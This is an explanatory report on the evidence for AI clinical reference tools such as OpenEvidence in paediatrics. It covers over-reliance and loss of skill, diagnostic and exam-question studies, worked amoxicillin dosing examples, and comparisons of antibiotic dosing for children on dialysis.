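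The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate that under-use does more damage than over-reliance when the tool is much better than the doctor, and less when the tool is worse. A doctor who trusts the tool more would reduce under-use but increase over-reliance. She could reduce both only by judging better when the tool is wrong, which depends on having the time and knowledge to check.

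The kind of advice probably matters too. The radiologists got a single category for each image and the Pakistani physicians got a diagnosis, both of which are easy to take in and adopt. In NOHARM, the AI's advice was a management plan that could include several tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up steps. A hurried physician could accept the main recommendation without checking it and miss useful advice later in the plan.

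Epocrates, a publisher of medical reference software, reports in a summary of the research that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found people reluctant to follow it, especially those with high expertise. A cardiologist may therefore dismiss a good answer about heart failure but accept a bad one about a skin rash. Doctors often ask OpenEvidence questions outside their specialty, according to the *JAMA* study reported by TechTarget, so many of them use it where they are least equipped to challenge its answers.

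The same summary describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. This improved results when people were better than the model and made them worse (presumably than the model alone) when the model was better. Epocrates cites a medical example, diagnostic cases on which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. In NOHARM, physicians fell short of many AI systems but still did better with AI than without it. The comparison with the model alone matters to a hospital considering automation, but a doctor who has to decide anyway will want to know whether she does better with the tool or without it.

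### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a tool may lose some of the skill she needs to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (in a 2025 study cited by Ben Shitrit and colleagues) measured how often experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancer, without the software. Before their clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the months after they began using it for some patients, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without it.

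That is a relative fall of about a fifth within a few months, among doctors who already had the skill. But this was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, so the doctors' workload or the mix of patients could have changed at the same time. The result is a good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to reference tools. Finding polyps takes constant visual attention, which could weaken quickly if a doctor gets used to waiting for a marker on the screen. Doctors who use a reference tool practise other skills, such as recalling facts, searching the literature and working out a plan. They have long looked up facts like drug doses in books and software, and few people think this makes them worse doctors. Search skills are more likely to suffer. Ben Shitrit and colleagues ask what would happen to a clinician's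 ability to find good literature after three months with language models, but they did not measure it.

Losing skill at forming a plan would matter most for supervision. A doctor who asks for a plan before she has thought of one gets less practice at noticing what an answer leaves out. Trainees are most at risk, because they may never acquire the skill, and early-career clinicians are the heaviest users of OpenEvidence. Researchers could test this by giving residents cases to solve without AI at the start of a year, allowing only some of them to use a reference tool at work, and testing them all again at the end. None of the studies of OpenEvidence so far has used a design like this.

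### The residents' study

One registered study follows trainees who use OpenEvidence with real patients (NCT07199231). Cambridge Health Alliance, a health system in Massachusetts, planned to enrol 20 residents in internal medicine, family medicine and psychiatry, including child psychiatry. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists the study as observational. It began in October 2025. Data collection for the main outcome was due to end in April 2026, and the whole study in September 2026. The registration, last updated in February 2026, contains no results.

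The residents first learn how to write prompts. For each clinical question, they then go through these steps:

1. State the question.
2. Ask OpenEvidence and save the answer.
3. State a conclusion based on that answer.
4. Look up the same question in a standard reference such as UpToDate or PubMed.
5. State a final conclusion, and report whether the reference changed it and whether OpenEvidence's answer raised any safety concerns.

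Experts then rate the residents' OpenEvidence-based decisions for clinical appropriateness on a ten-point scale. The researchers also compare OpenEvidence's answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

This design shows more about whether the tool aids or replaces judgement than a count of queries or a satisfaction score does, because it records what the resident would have done on the tool's advice alone. If checking the standard reference often changes the conclusion, residents who skip that check are taking a real risk. If it rarely does, the check may not be worth the time, although both sources could still be wrong.

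The residents state their question at the start but not their own provisional answer, so the study can't measure how often OpenEvidence makes a plan better or worse. Because the study requires the second look-up to protect patients, it also can't measure how often residents would check on their own. With 20 residents at one health system, it could find common problems but would probably miss rare, dangerous ones.

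### Studies of real patients

Few studies have tracked AI advice through to its effect on patients. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which introduces a review by the research network that ran NOHARM, warns that many claims of physician-level performance come from narrow tests. These tests leave out much of the uncertainty, missing information and complicated workflow of everyday care.

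Korom and colleagues' 2025 study of primary care in Nairobi is closer to everyday care than most studies. It covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had software that read the patient's record during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the software. But there was no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better, which was about 4% in each group.

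The Kenyan software intervened without being asked, whereas reference tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI respond only to questions. That difference could matter a great deal, given that 29 of the 101 physicians in NOHARM never sent the assistant a message. A doctor who doesn't realise she has made a mistake has no reason to look it up. The clinicians in Nairobi also worked with different patients and resources from most American users of OpenEvidence, so those users may not see the same size of benefit.

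None of these studies measured what happened to patients whose doctors used a reference tool. The residents' study will rate decisions, and NOHARM scored written plans. Part of the difficulty is that serious harm is uncommon, so a trial needs a very large number of patients to detect a change. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer a serious avoidable harm and that a tool would reduce this to 0.8%. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

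*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Here that gives 16 × 0.009 × 0.991 / 0.002², or about 36,000 patients per group. The true number would be higher if researchers randomised doctors or clinics instead of individual patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. A trial of that size would be expensive, but OpenEvidence's users send more than a million questions a day, so there are enough doctors and patients to run one.

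## How well does AI diagnose children and answer paediatric questions?

General-purpose models answer most paediatric exam questions correctly, and in a test on childhood rashes two of them scored higher than the typical specialist. There is much less evidence on the reference tools that doctors use. Of the main studies of diagnosis, only one included OpenEvidence, which named the right disease in 18 or 19 of 25 difficult cases. The highest figure for doctors and AI together, 94.3%, comes from combining two separate lists of diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how well doctors diagnose when they use a tool.

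### Why children are harder to diagnose from text

A language model depends on the numbers and words that a doctor types, and both are harder to interpret when the patient is a child. Normal heart rates, breathing rates, blood pressures and many laboratory values change with age. A resting heart rate of 150, for example, is ordinary in a newborn but a warning sign in a ten-year-old. If the doctor leaves out the exact age, or the model uses adult values, a sick child's results can appear normal.

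Rare diseases also matter more in paediatrics. Many inherited disorders first cause symptoms in infancy, so a paediatrician examining a drowsy, vomiting baby has to consider metabolic diseases that a doctor who treats adults may never see. Models have fewer descriptions of these diseases to learn from than of common ones.

A child's medical history usually comes from a parent. A baby can't say where it hurts, and a mother who says her son "isn't himself" may be describing pain, an infection or a bad night. The doctor can examine the boy and ask more questions, but the AI model gets only the doctor's summary of what the mother said.

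*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers trained most of these models mainly on adult data, so their answers may fit adults better than children. The paper describes this as a risk that still needs study.

### Studies of real patient records

Huang and colleagues looked for studies that ran a language model on real clinical text about children, such as doctors' notes or scan reports. Their search covered January 2020 to July 2025 and returned 4,115 results. Forty studies qualified, all published since 2023, and 24 of them dealt with diagnosis. All 40 analysed old patient records, and none tested a model that doctors were using in live care.

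Only nine of the 40 studies reported data on children from birth to age five. Another 24 didn't say which age groups they covered. Some of these probably included young children, but readers can't tell how well the model performed on them. This gap is serious because the same illness can look different at two months and at twelve years.

Twenty-seven of the studies reported strong performance, while 11 mentioned that the models lacked paediatric or other specialist knowledge or misread medical terms. A study could fall into both groups. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results. Seven studies had fewer than 50 patients, and only 12 analysed the models' errors. The evidence justifies better trials, but it is too limited to support a general claim about accuracy in children.

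The review names no AI clinical reference tool. Versions of GPT appeared in 29 of the studies and Meta's Llama in nine. The review did not cover exam questions or invented cases, on which the models have their most impressive scores.

### Exam questions about children

The preprint *ARE LLMS READY FOR PEDIATRICS?* compares eight general-purpose models on 1,461 adult-medicine questions and 1,653 paediatric questions from MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions that Vishwanath's team also used. Five models did significantly worse on the paediatric questions, by more than ten percentage points in the worst case. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each scored about the same on both sets.

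GPT-4o performed most evenly, answering 83.57% of the adult questions and 83.18% of the paediatric ones correctly. With this many questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points either way, so GPT-4o probably had no large weakness in paediatrics. But the two sets contained different questions, so the other models' scores may have dropped partly because the paediatric questions were harder, though that should have lowered GPT-4o's score too.

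The preprint suggests that "more recent and advanced" models handle paediatrics better, but the release dates don't fit this very well. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the paediatric questions, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro did not. Flash belongs to Google's smaller and cheaper line, so a model's overall strength may matter more than its age. A hospital that picks a cheap, fast model may therefore lose more accuracy for children than for adults.

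Mansoor, Ibrahim and Hamide (2025) reported higher scores in *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions*. In February 2025 they gave three general-purpose models 266 multiple-choice questions from an American Academy of Pediatrics self-assessment, which doctors use to prepare for certification as paediatricians. DeepSeek-R1 answered 261 correctly (98.1%), GPT-4.5 answered 257 (96.6%) and the older GPT-4 answered 220 (82.7%). The four-question gap between the first two could easily be due to chance.

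It isn't entirely clear which DeepSeek model scored the 98.1%. The published paper calls it DeepSeek-R1, but the preprint by Mansoor and colleagues calls it "DeepSeek 7B v2.5", which suggests a much smaller model. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which name is right.

DeepSeek, the strongest model, made only five mistakes, but all of them concerned metabolic disorders or rare genetic syndromes, the kind of disease that a paediatrician is most likely to want help with. These subjects also accounted for 27 of GPT-4's 46 mistakes, and the rest concerned medication doses and growth measurements. The models missed largely different questions, so a doctor who compared their answers might catch some errors.

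### Pass rates and correct answers

Mansoor and colleagues compare the models' scores, meaning the share of questions answered correctly, with the share of doctors who pass the American paediatric board exam at the first attempt, which was 80% in 2022 and 89% in 2024. They describe DeepSeek's 98.1% as above the typical pass rate and GPT-4's 82.7% as comparable to its lower range, but acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that scores and pass rates measure different things.

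Suppose 100 doctors sit an exam with a pass mark of 70%. Eighty-five of them answer 78% of the questions correctly and pass, and the other 15 answer 65% correctly and fail. The pass rate is 85%, but the doctors' average score is

0.85 × 78% + 0.15 × 65% ≈ 76%

A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would appear to fall five points below the pass rate, even if it had outscored every doctor who took the test.

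The board doesn't publish its pass mark. Mansoor and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 70% of questions correct, based on historical reports and candidates' feedback, and say that successful candidates typically average more than 80%. If these figures are right, GPT-4 would have passed comfortably with a fairly ordinary score, and the other two models would have done much better than most candidates. The comparison is rough, because the doctors answered different questions, under time pressure and supervision.

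A better method is to give doctors and models the same questions. *Assessing the capability of large language models in answering pediatric critical care board-style questions* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions on the intensive care of children to test six fellows, who are doctors training in that specialty, and eight open-source models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Llama-3.3-70B got 78% right, and Phi-4, about a fifth of its size, got 75%. The researchers found both comparable to the fellows.

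The result is encouraging for hospitals that don't want to send a child's details to an outside company, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's score ran from 69% to 86%, and six fellows are too few to represent their specialty. The models were also small compared with commercial systems, so their scores may not indicate what the best models can do.

The models did well on ethics but poorly on calculations, which Chanci and colleagues consider a prohibitive weakness for now. Doctors in intensive care calculate drug and fluid doses for children of very different weights, and a mistake can do harm within minutes. A model's average score can hide this weakness because correct answers on ethics offset wrong answers on calculations.

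None of these three exam studies tested an AI clinical reference tool. Exam questions also usually supply the child's age and a clear history, so the models didn't have to work from a parent's vague account.

### Difficult cases

In early 2024 a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* suggested that ChatGPT was very poor at diagnosing children. Researchers at Cohen Children's Medical Center in New York gave it 100 published paediatric cases. According to Axios' *ChatGPT had a high error rate for pediatric cases* (2024), it misdiagnosed 72 and gave too broad a diagnosis for another 11, leaving 17 correct. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so ChatGPT would probably have scored higher on ordinary patients. The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced that model several times.

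Newer systems did far better on difficult cases in October 2025. *Large Language Models as Decision Support Tools in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (Feiner, Castle and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose products and OpenEvidence on 25 complex or rare emergency cases chosen by a panel of academic doctors. Each system had to produce a diagnosis and a differential diagnosis.

| System | Correct diagnoses out of 25 | Share |
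|---|---|---|
| Claude | 24 | 96% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23 | 92% |
| Perplexity | 22 | 88% |
| Gemini | 20 | 80% |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and OpenEvidence | 18 or 19 each | 72–76% |

The study's abstract doesn't give separate scores for the last three systems. OpenEvidence must be one of them, because the abstract names the four that scored higher. The abstract also reports that OpenEvidence and DeepSeek did better than the others at "targeted clinical question-answering" and scenario-based reasoning, but gives no figures for either.

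OpenEvidence could well be weaker at naming a disease than at answering a narrow question, because a tool that searches the literature works best when the doctor knows what to search for. If she asks how to treat Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects young children, the software can find the guideline, but a description of a three-year-old with fever, red eyes and a rash matches papers on many illnesses. This explanation would also fit the early studies of OpenEvidence, in which the tool did best on questions covered by a guideline. Feiner and colleagues didn't test it, though.

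The ranking is uncertain. A system that got 18 of 25 cases right has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 86%, and only five or six cases separated OpenEvidence from Claude. Feiner and colleagues report that accuracy differed significantly between the systems (P < 0.05), but an ordinary chi-square test on their published percentages gives a P value between about 0.13 and 0.18, which is not significant. They may have used another test or more detailed scores, but the published numbers alone are weak evidence that Claude is better than OpenEvidence at diagnosing children.

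The paper also concludes that several models approached expert-level performance, but its abstract reports no expert scores on these cases. The academic panel picked the cases, but a case that looks hard to a panel may be well described in the literature, where a model could have learned it. For most emergency departments, a more useful test would have the same number of cases but more ordinary patients, and paediatricians would answer alongside the software.

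### Childhood rashes

Rashes are a common reason for children to see a doctor, and they can be hard to diagnose. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* explains that different diseases can look alike, especially early on, and that a rash may change over time. Most rashes are harmless, but a few are signs of meningococcal infection or another emergency.

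The largest comparison with doctors comes from Turkey. Gençeli, Metin Akcan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems*, used the cases of 61 real patients from their clinic in Konya, who had 23 conditions between them. Two specialists in children's infections turned each case into a multiple-choice question with one photograph and a description of the clinical findings. In the second half of 2025, the researchers gave the questions to 156 paediatric specialists, 107 residents and three general-purpose AI systems, but they didn't test a clinical reference tool.

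| Who answered | Correct out of 61 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 53 | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 82.0% |
| Specialists (median) | 46 | 75.4% |
| Fourth-year residents (median) | 45 | 73.8% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 44 | 72.1% |
| All residents (median) | 41 | 67.2% |

With 263 clinicians, the study can place the models among doctors much better than the usual comparison with a handful. Even so, its description of ChatGPT and Gemini as outside the expected range of specialist accuracy is too strong. The range in question, 44.83 to 47.17, is the confidence interval for the specialists' median. Gençeli and colleagues calculated it as

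46 ± 1.82 × 8 / √156

where 8 is the spread of the middle half of specialists' scores. This interval expresses how precisely the study measured the typical specialist, and not how much specialists differ from one another. If four times as many specialists had taken part, the interval would have been half as wide, even though the doctors were just as varied.

The middle half of specialists scored between 42 and 50, so at least a quarter of them equalled or beat Gemini, and at most a quarter matched ChatGPT's 53. ChatGPT therefore did as well as a very good specialist on this test.

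The differences between the models are less certain. Gençeli and colleagues write that ChatGPT outperformed Copilot, with a P value of 0.022. But they had set a stricter threshold of 0.016 because they made three comparisons, and the result does not meet it. They also tested each model only once, and a second run might have changed its score by a few cases.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini identified every case of measles, impetigo, shingles and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction usually caused by a drug. They all missed every insect bite. ChatGPT and Copilot recognised 40% of scabies cases, while Gemini recognised 80%. The researchers think the models do well when a disease closely matches its textbook description and badly when the diagnosis depends on context, such as what the child was exposed to.

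A doctor who suspects scabies asks whether anyone else at home is itching, and the answer may decide the diagnosis. The model can't use that information if the doctor hasn't asked. Missing an insect bite may only lead to unnecessary tests, but a child whose scabies is missed goes untreated and can infect the rest of the family.

An earlier study by the same group shows how much the doctor's information contributes. The models' accuracy fell as low as 30.6% when they had only photographs. With clinical findings as well, ChatGPT reached 86.9%, the same figure as in the new study, so the two studies may share many cases. A parent or doctor who uploads a photograph with no history is therefore giving the model much less information than it had when it scored best.

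Gençeli and colleagues contrast their result with the *JAMA Pediatrics* study, which they say used ChatGPT 3.5. They attribute the change from 83% wrong to 87% right to newer models and better clinical information. Both probably helped, but the tests also differed in difficulty. The Turkish questions listed the possible answers and mostly covered common diseases, while the model in the older study had to diagnose published case challenges. A list helps most with diseases that a model or a doctor would not have thought of. The researchers acknowledge that the multiple-choice format may overstate accuracy.

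All the patients came from one hospital, and none had either of the two darkest skin types on the scale the researchers used. Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, so the models could be less accurate for children with those skin types. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine*, a perspective article that discusses the study, adds that no deep-learning application has yet been validated for children's skin conditions in emergency departments.

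Some software diagnoses a single childhood disease very well. Gençeli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which machine-learning models for Kawasaki disease had pooled accuracies above 89%. But a doctor would use such a model only if she already suspected Kawasaki disease. General-purpose models and reference tools could be more useful earlier, when she doesn't yet know which disease to test for.

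### The 94.3% figure for clinicians and AI

In a study published in *Pediatric Investigation* in March 2026, Launes and colleagues tested language models on real clinical notes from children with common and rare diseases. According to the news release, AI and clinicians together improve paediatric diagnosis (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). The study seems to have tested only language models, not reference tools that cite medical literature.

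The combined figure, 94.3%, is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared in either the clinician's or the model's top five. Nobody had to choose between the two lists, so a case counts as solved even if the clinician never thought of the disease and would have rejected the model's suggestion.

A small example with 20 children shows what this leaves out.

| | Model's list has the diagnosis | Model's list doesn't |
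|---|---|---|
| Clinician's list has it | 11 | 4 |
| Clinician's list doesn't | 3 | 2 |

The clinician's list contains the diagnosis for 15 children (75%) and the model's for 14 (70%). Both lists contain it for 11 children, only the clinician's for 4, and only the model's for 3, so at least one list contains it for 18 children (90%).

Suppose the clinician reads the model's list and then writes a new one. To reach 90%, she has to adopt the right suggestion in all three cases that only the model solved and keep her own right answer in all four that only she solved. If she adopts one of the three and drops one of the four, she gets 11 + 3 + 1 = 15 cases right, the same as without the model. If she adopts none and drops one, she gets 14 right, one fewer than she would have alone.

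The combined figure is therefore the highest score a doctor could get by choosing from the two lists. (A suggestion might also remind her of a disease on neither list, but the figure doesn't measure that.) The figure can't fall below the better of the two separate scores, so it would look good even if the model's advice misled doctors in practice. Radiologists and physicians followed mistaken suggestions in the experiments with wrong advice described earlier, so we can't assume that doctors would always keep the right diagnosis.

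Combining lists of possible diagnoses can also turn moderate scores into a high one. If two lists each contained the correct diagnosis 76% of the time and their misses were unrelated, both would miss it in 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of cases, so the combined list would contain it in about 94%. In practice, the same cases tend to be hard for everyone, so the separate scores would have to be higher than 76% for the combined score to reach 94%. Adding a second doctor's list would also raise the score, so a fair test of the model's contribution would compare that gain with the gain from adding the model's list.

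Even if the combined list includes the right diagnosis, the doctor still has to decide which disease is most likely and which would be most dangerous to miss. Two lists of five can contain ten different diseases, and the right one may be ranked last. She can't test a sick toddler for all ten, because blood tests hurt and some scans require sedation.

Launes said that "AI systems perform best when they are part of a continuous clinical process", in which clinicians keep gathering and checking the information they give the model. This view is reasonable and fits the rash study, where the models did well only when given a doctor's findings.

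## How reliable is AI advice on treating children?

General-purpose models can usually do the arithmetic for a child's dose but are less reliable at choosing a regimen or detecting a wrong one. In a small study of antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure, OpenEvidence did better than five general-purpose products, though it sometimes gave a different dose when researchers repeated the question. Researchers have tested the reference tools on very few questions about treating children, so there is no good estimate of how often their advice is right.

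### Why treatment differs in children

Most adults take a standard dose of a common drug, but doctors calculate a child's dose from weight or, for some drugs, body surface area. Age also matters because a newborn's liver and kidneys clear many drugs more slowly than an older child's. Some drugs also carry risks specific to newborns. Pediatric Pearls' *Clinical Insights* (2026), a newsletter for paediatricians, suggests considering the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a newborn only case by case and if, among other conditions, the baby has had no calcium in the past 48 hours and has no significant jaundice. A model that only scaled down the adult dose would miss these conditions.

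Paediatricians prescribe many drugs off-label, meaning for an age group or illness the regulator has not approved. Companies run fewer drug trials in children, so doctors often have to work out doses from research on adults, according to the legal analysis *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026). An AI tool that searches the literature may likewise find only adult studies, cite them correctly and still recommend a dose that doesn't suit a child.

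The evidence is mixed on whether medication errors are more common in children than in adults. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review that put the rate at 31% for children and 13% for adults. According to the legal analysis, the rates are broadly comparable, but the potential for harm is much greater in children.

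Vaccine schedules vary between countries, so a correct answer in one country can be wrong in another. Kenya, for example, routinely gives babies the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, but the United States does not. Doctors within the United States may also follow different schedules, since the American Academy of Pediatrics released its own for 2026.

### Working out a dose

Suppose a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg has a middle-ear infection that needs an antibiotic. The dosing table in AAP's *Initial Antibiotic Management* recommends 80–90 mg of amoxicillin per kilogram per day, split into two doses. At the top of that range, with a liquid that contains 400 mg in every 5 mL, the calculation is:

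12 kg × 90 mg/kg = 1,080 mg a day

1,080 mg ÷ 2 = 540 mg per dose

540 mg ÷ 400 mg × 5 mL = 6.75 mL per dose

Children's Wisconsin's *Acute Otitis Media (AOM) Clinical Guideline* (2025) has the same regimen. The AAP's full guideline, *The diagnosis and management of acute otitis media*, dates from 2013, but Guideline Central's *AAP Diagnosis and Management of Acute Otitis Media Guideline Summary* (2013) still listed it in May 2026.

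The most obvious mistake is to read the daily figure as a single dose. The child would then get 1,080 mg, or 13.5 mL, twice a day, which is double the right amount. The opposite mistake can also happen, because some hospitals write the regimen per dose. *Acute Otitis Media*, a guideline from the University of California, San Francisco, gives it as 45 mg/kg twice a day. If a doctor or a model mistakes 45 mg/kg for the daily total, the child gets only 270 mg each time, which may not cure the infection.

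Checking the doubled figure against a maximum dose might reveal the mistake, depending on the reference. UCSF and Children's Wisconsin both limit each dose to 1,000 mg, so 1,080 mg would be too high, but the AAP table allows up to 2,000 mg. These limits also lead to different doses for bigger children. At 45 mg/kg, a 30 kg child would get 1,350 mg per dose under the AAP table but 1,000 mg at UCSF. Both figures come from reputable American sources, and a doctor who reads only one of them in an AI answer might not realise there is another.

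The right dose also depends on age and diagnosis. Shirley (2025), in a University of Florida treatment pathway, recommends 30 mg/kg a day for babies up to three months old. A 5 kg baby would get 75 mg twice a day, and the older child's regimen would give three times as much. For strep throat, the AAP recommends 50 mg/kg once a day, or 600 mg for the 12 kg child. The volume to give depends on the liquid's concentration. If the pharmacy supplies 250 mg in 5 mL and the parent still gives 6.75 mL, the child gets about 338 mg instead of 540 mg.

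A doctor who asks an AI tool for "the amoxicillin dose for an ear infection" has left out most of this information and assumed that the child needs amoxicillin. The tool could calculate the dose correctly without mentioning that UCSF recommends watching many children aged two or over for 48 to 72 hours before giving antibiotics, if their symptoms are mild and the ear isn't discharging.

Published guidelines can contain mistakes as well. Stanford Children's Health's *Acute Otitis Media* notes that in 2014 the journal corrected a dosage error in the text of the AAP guideline. A tool that retrieved the uncorrected article could quote it accurately and still give the wrong dosage.

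### Tests of arithmetic and prescribing

Levin and colleagues tested only the arithmetic. In the summer of 2024, they gave nine calculations to 101 nurses who worked with children and to three general-purpose models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude answered all nine correctly, the nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-source model, got six right.

One question asked how many millilitres of the painkiller dipyrone to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg/kg, from a bottle with 1.25 g in every 5 mL. The answer is 0.4 mL. Because the question supplied the dose per kilogram, the models didn't have to choose a drug or judge whether the regimen suited the child. A perfect score on only nine questions is also compatible with an error rate as high as 28% on similar questions. The models were much faster than the nurses, but the nurses' times varied so widely that some had probably left the online survey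 open.

Models did worse when they had to find the mistake themselves. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose products on 60 paediatric cases written for the study, each given in English and Arabic. Half the cases contained one error in the dose, frequency or choice of drug.

| Product | Correct in English | Correct in Arabic |
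|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 73.3% |

GPT-4o's 76.7% is well below its perfect score in the arithmetic test, which suggests that checking a prescription is harder than calculating a dose someone else has chosen. All four products were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 cases. Copilot led GPT-5 in English by three cases, but Copilot had moved to GPT-5 that month, so the difference may be due to chance.

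In English, Copilot found 29 of the 30 errors but also flagged seven of the 30 correct prescriptions. This false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem in a real clinic, where far fewer than half of prescriptions are likely to be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions contained an error, Copilot would, at the same rates, find about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 222 of the other 950, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right.

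These cases were also simpler than real ones, since each was complete and had at most one error. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) used a Chinese benchmark with more than 200 real paediatric cases to test how models responded to new information. Most of the models struggled to adapt when a patient's condition changed.

Models seem to do better where the treatment is standard. Hannah Harp, a physician who summarises research for JournalFeed, describes an Italian study of AI antibiotic advice for children in primary care. Of the experts' ratings, 73.1% were 4 or higher, and the model did best on conditions with clear guidelines, such as ear infections and sore throats. Harp expected this because outpatient antibiotic choice is fairly straightforward, and she wants to see the model tested on more nuanced cases.

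### Antibiotics for children on dialysis

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence and five general-purpose products on much harder dosing questions. Two of their three invented patients were children on continuous kidney replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for the critically ill. One was an 11-year-old boy who needed the antibiotic cefepime after a bone marrow transplant, and the other was a two-year-old girl with liver failure who needed meropenem. The third was a 25-year-old woman with kidney failure who was not on dialysis.

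Dialysis removes some of the antibiotic along with the waste, so the dose depends partly on how fast the machine runs. Doctors state that speed relative to a standard adult body surface of 1.73 m². The girl's surface was 0.3 m² and her machine was set to 8,000 mL an hour per 1.73 m², so the actual flow was

8,000 × 0.3 / 1.73 ≈ 1,390 mL an hour

Her kidneys also still worked to some extent, which removed more of the drug.

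The six researchers, including kidney specialists and pharmacists, first agreed on suitable regimens based on the literature and their own experience. Each then put all three cases to the free version of every product between July and September 2025. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To measure consistency, each researcher asked one product the same questions three times.

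| Product | Agreed with the literature | Agreed with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose on repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

OpenEvidence came first on all three measures. It cited real papers in every answer, and all of them suited the patient's age and condition. This is the best evidence so far that a reference tool has an advantage in advising on children's treatment, where the relevant studies are hard to find and a general-purpose model may not have learned them.

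OpenEvidence's answers still varied. A variation of 50% means that if the lowest daily dose was 1,000 mg, the highest was 1,500 mg, and a doctor who got one answer would not have seen the other. Only half of the answers included a statement of uncertainty. Agreement with Lexicomp was also lower, so a hospital pharmacist who checked an answer against it would often have found a different regimen. OpenEvidence was not necessarily wrong in those cases, because experts disagree about these doses and a standard reference may lag behind the research.

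Claude calculated the two-year-old's dialysis flow correctly but made mistakes in her meropenem dose that would be easy to miss. It recommended a continuous infusion of 320–400 mg a day. For a 10 kg child that is 32–40 mg/kg a day, at most half of the 80–120 mg/kg that the researchers considered right. Claude also gave the hourly rate as 13–17 mg/kg, when it should have been 13–17 mg in total to match the daily dose. A nurse who set the pump by the hourly rate would have given ten times the daily dose Claude had recommended. Hambrick and colleagues warn that equations can make such an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

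Three cases are too few to establish how accurate any product is in general, and the study's averages include the adult patient. The researchers also wrote unusually precise questions, even specifying the filter in the dialysis machine. A doctor with less experience of these drugs would probably leave out some of those details and would be less likely to notice a bad answer.

Reference tools can disagree about much simpler treatments. In *Doximity GPT vs OpenEvidence*, liminalmd, a paediatric gastroenterologist, asked both tools about omeprazole-type drugs for children with eosinophilic oesophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. OpenEvidence limited omeprazole to 20 mg twice a day, while Doximity's tool allowed 40 mg per dose, which the doctor considered closer to guidelines. OpenEvidence allowed higher doses only after the doctor asked about them in a follow-up question. This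 was a single comparison, and liminalmd used to sit on Doximity's medical advisory board, but it illustrates how a doctor who doesn't know enough to question a tool's first answer could underdose a large teenager.

The same doctor praises a Doximity feature that answers drug queries from a database of more than 3,200 entries. This avoids the risk of an invented dose, but the doctor still has to select the right entry and use it to work out the dose for the child's weight.

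### How paediatricians change their answers

*Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Physicians* (NCT07179861), a study registered by Haseki Training and Research Hospital in Istanbul, covers both the accuracy of AI doses and what doctors do with AI suggestions. The hospital planned to recruit about 30 general paediatricians in their first ten years as specialists and randomise them into two groups of about 15.

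Doctors in one group answered each written case once. Those in the other group answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, saw suggestions from five unnamed AI tools, and could then keep or change their answer. The main outcomes are the tools' accuracy in diagnosis, in interpreting tests and in medication dosing. A dose counts as correct if its amount (by weight or body surface), route and frequency meet paediatric standards.

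Unlike the study of residents using OpenEvidence, this design records what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers can count how often the advice corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong. The record mentions capturing changes in the doctors' dosing answers, but the listed outcome for the doctors' accuracy covers only diagnosis.

Data collection took two weeks and ended on 10 September 2025. The researchers submitted the registration a day later, so it can't show that they chose their outcomes before seeing the data. The copy of the record on Syfrah (2025), last updated that month, lists the study as completed but contains no results.

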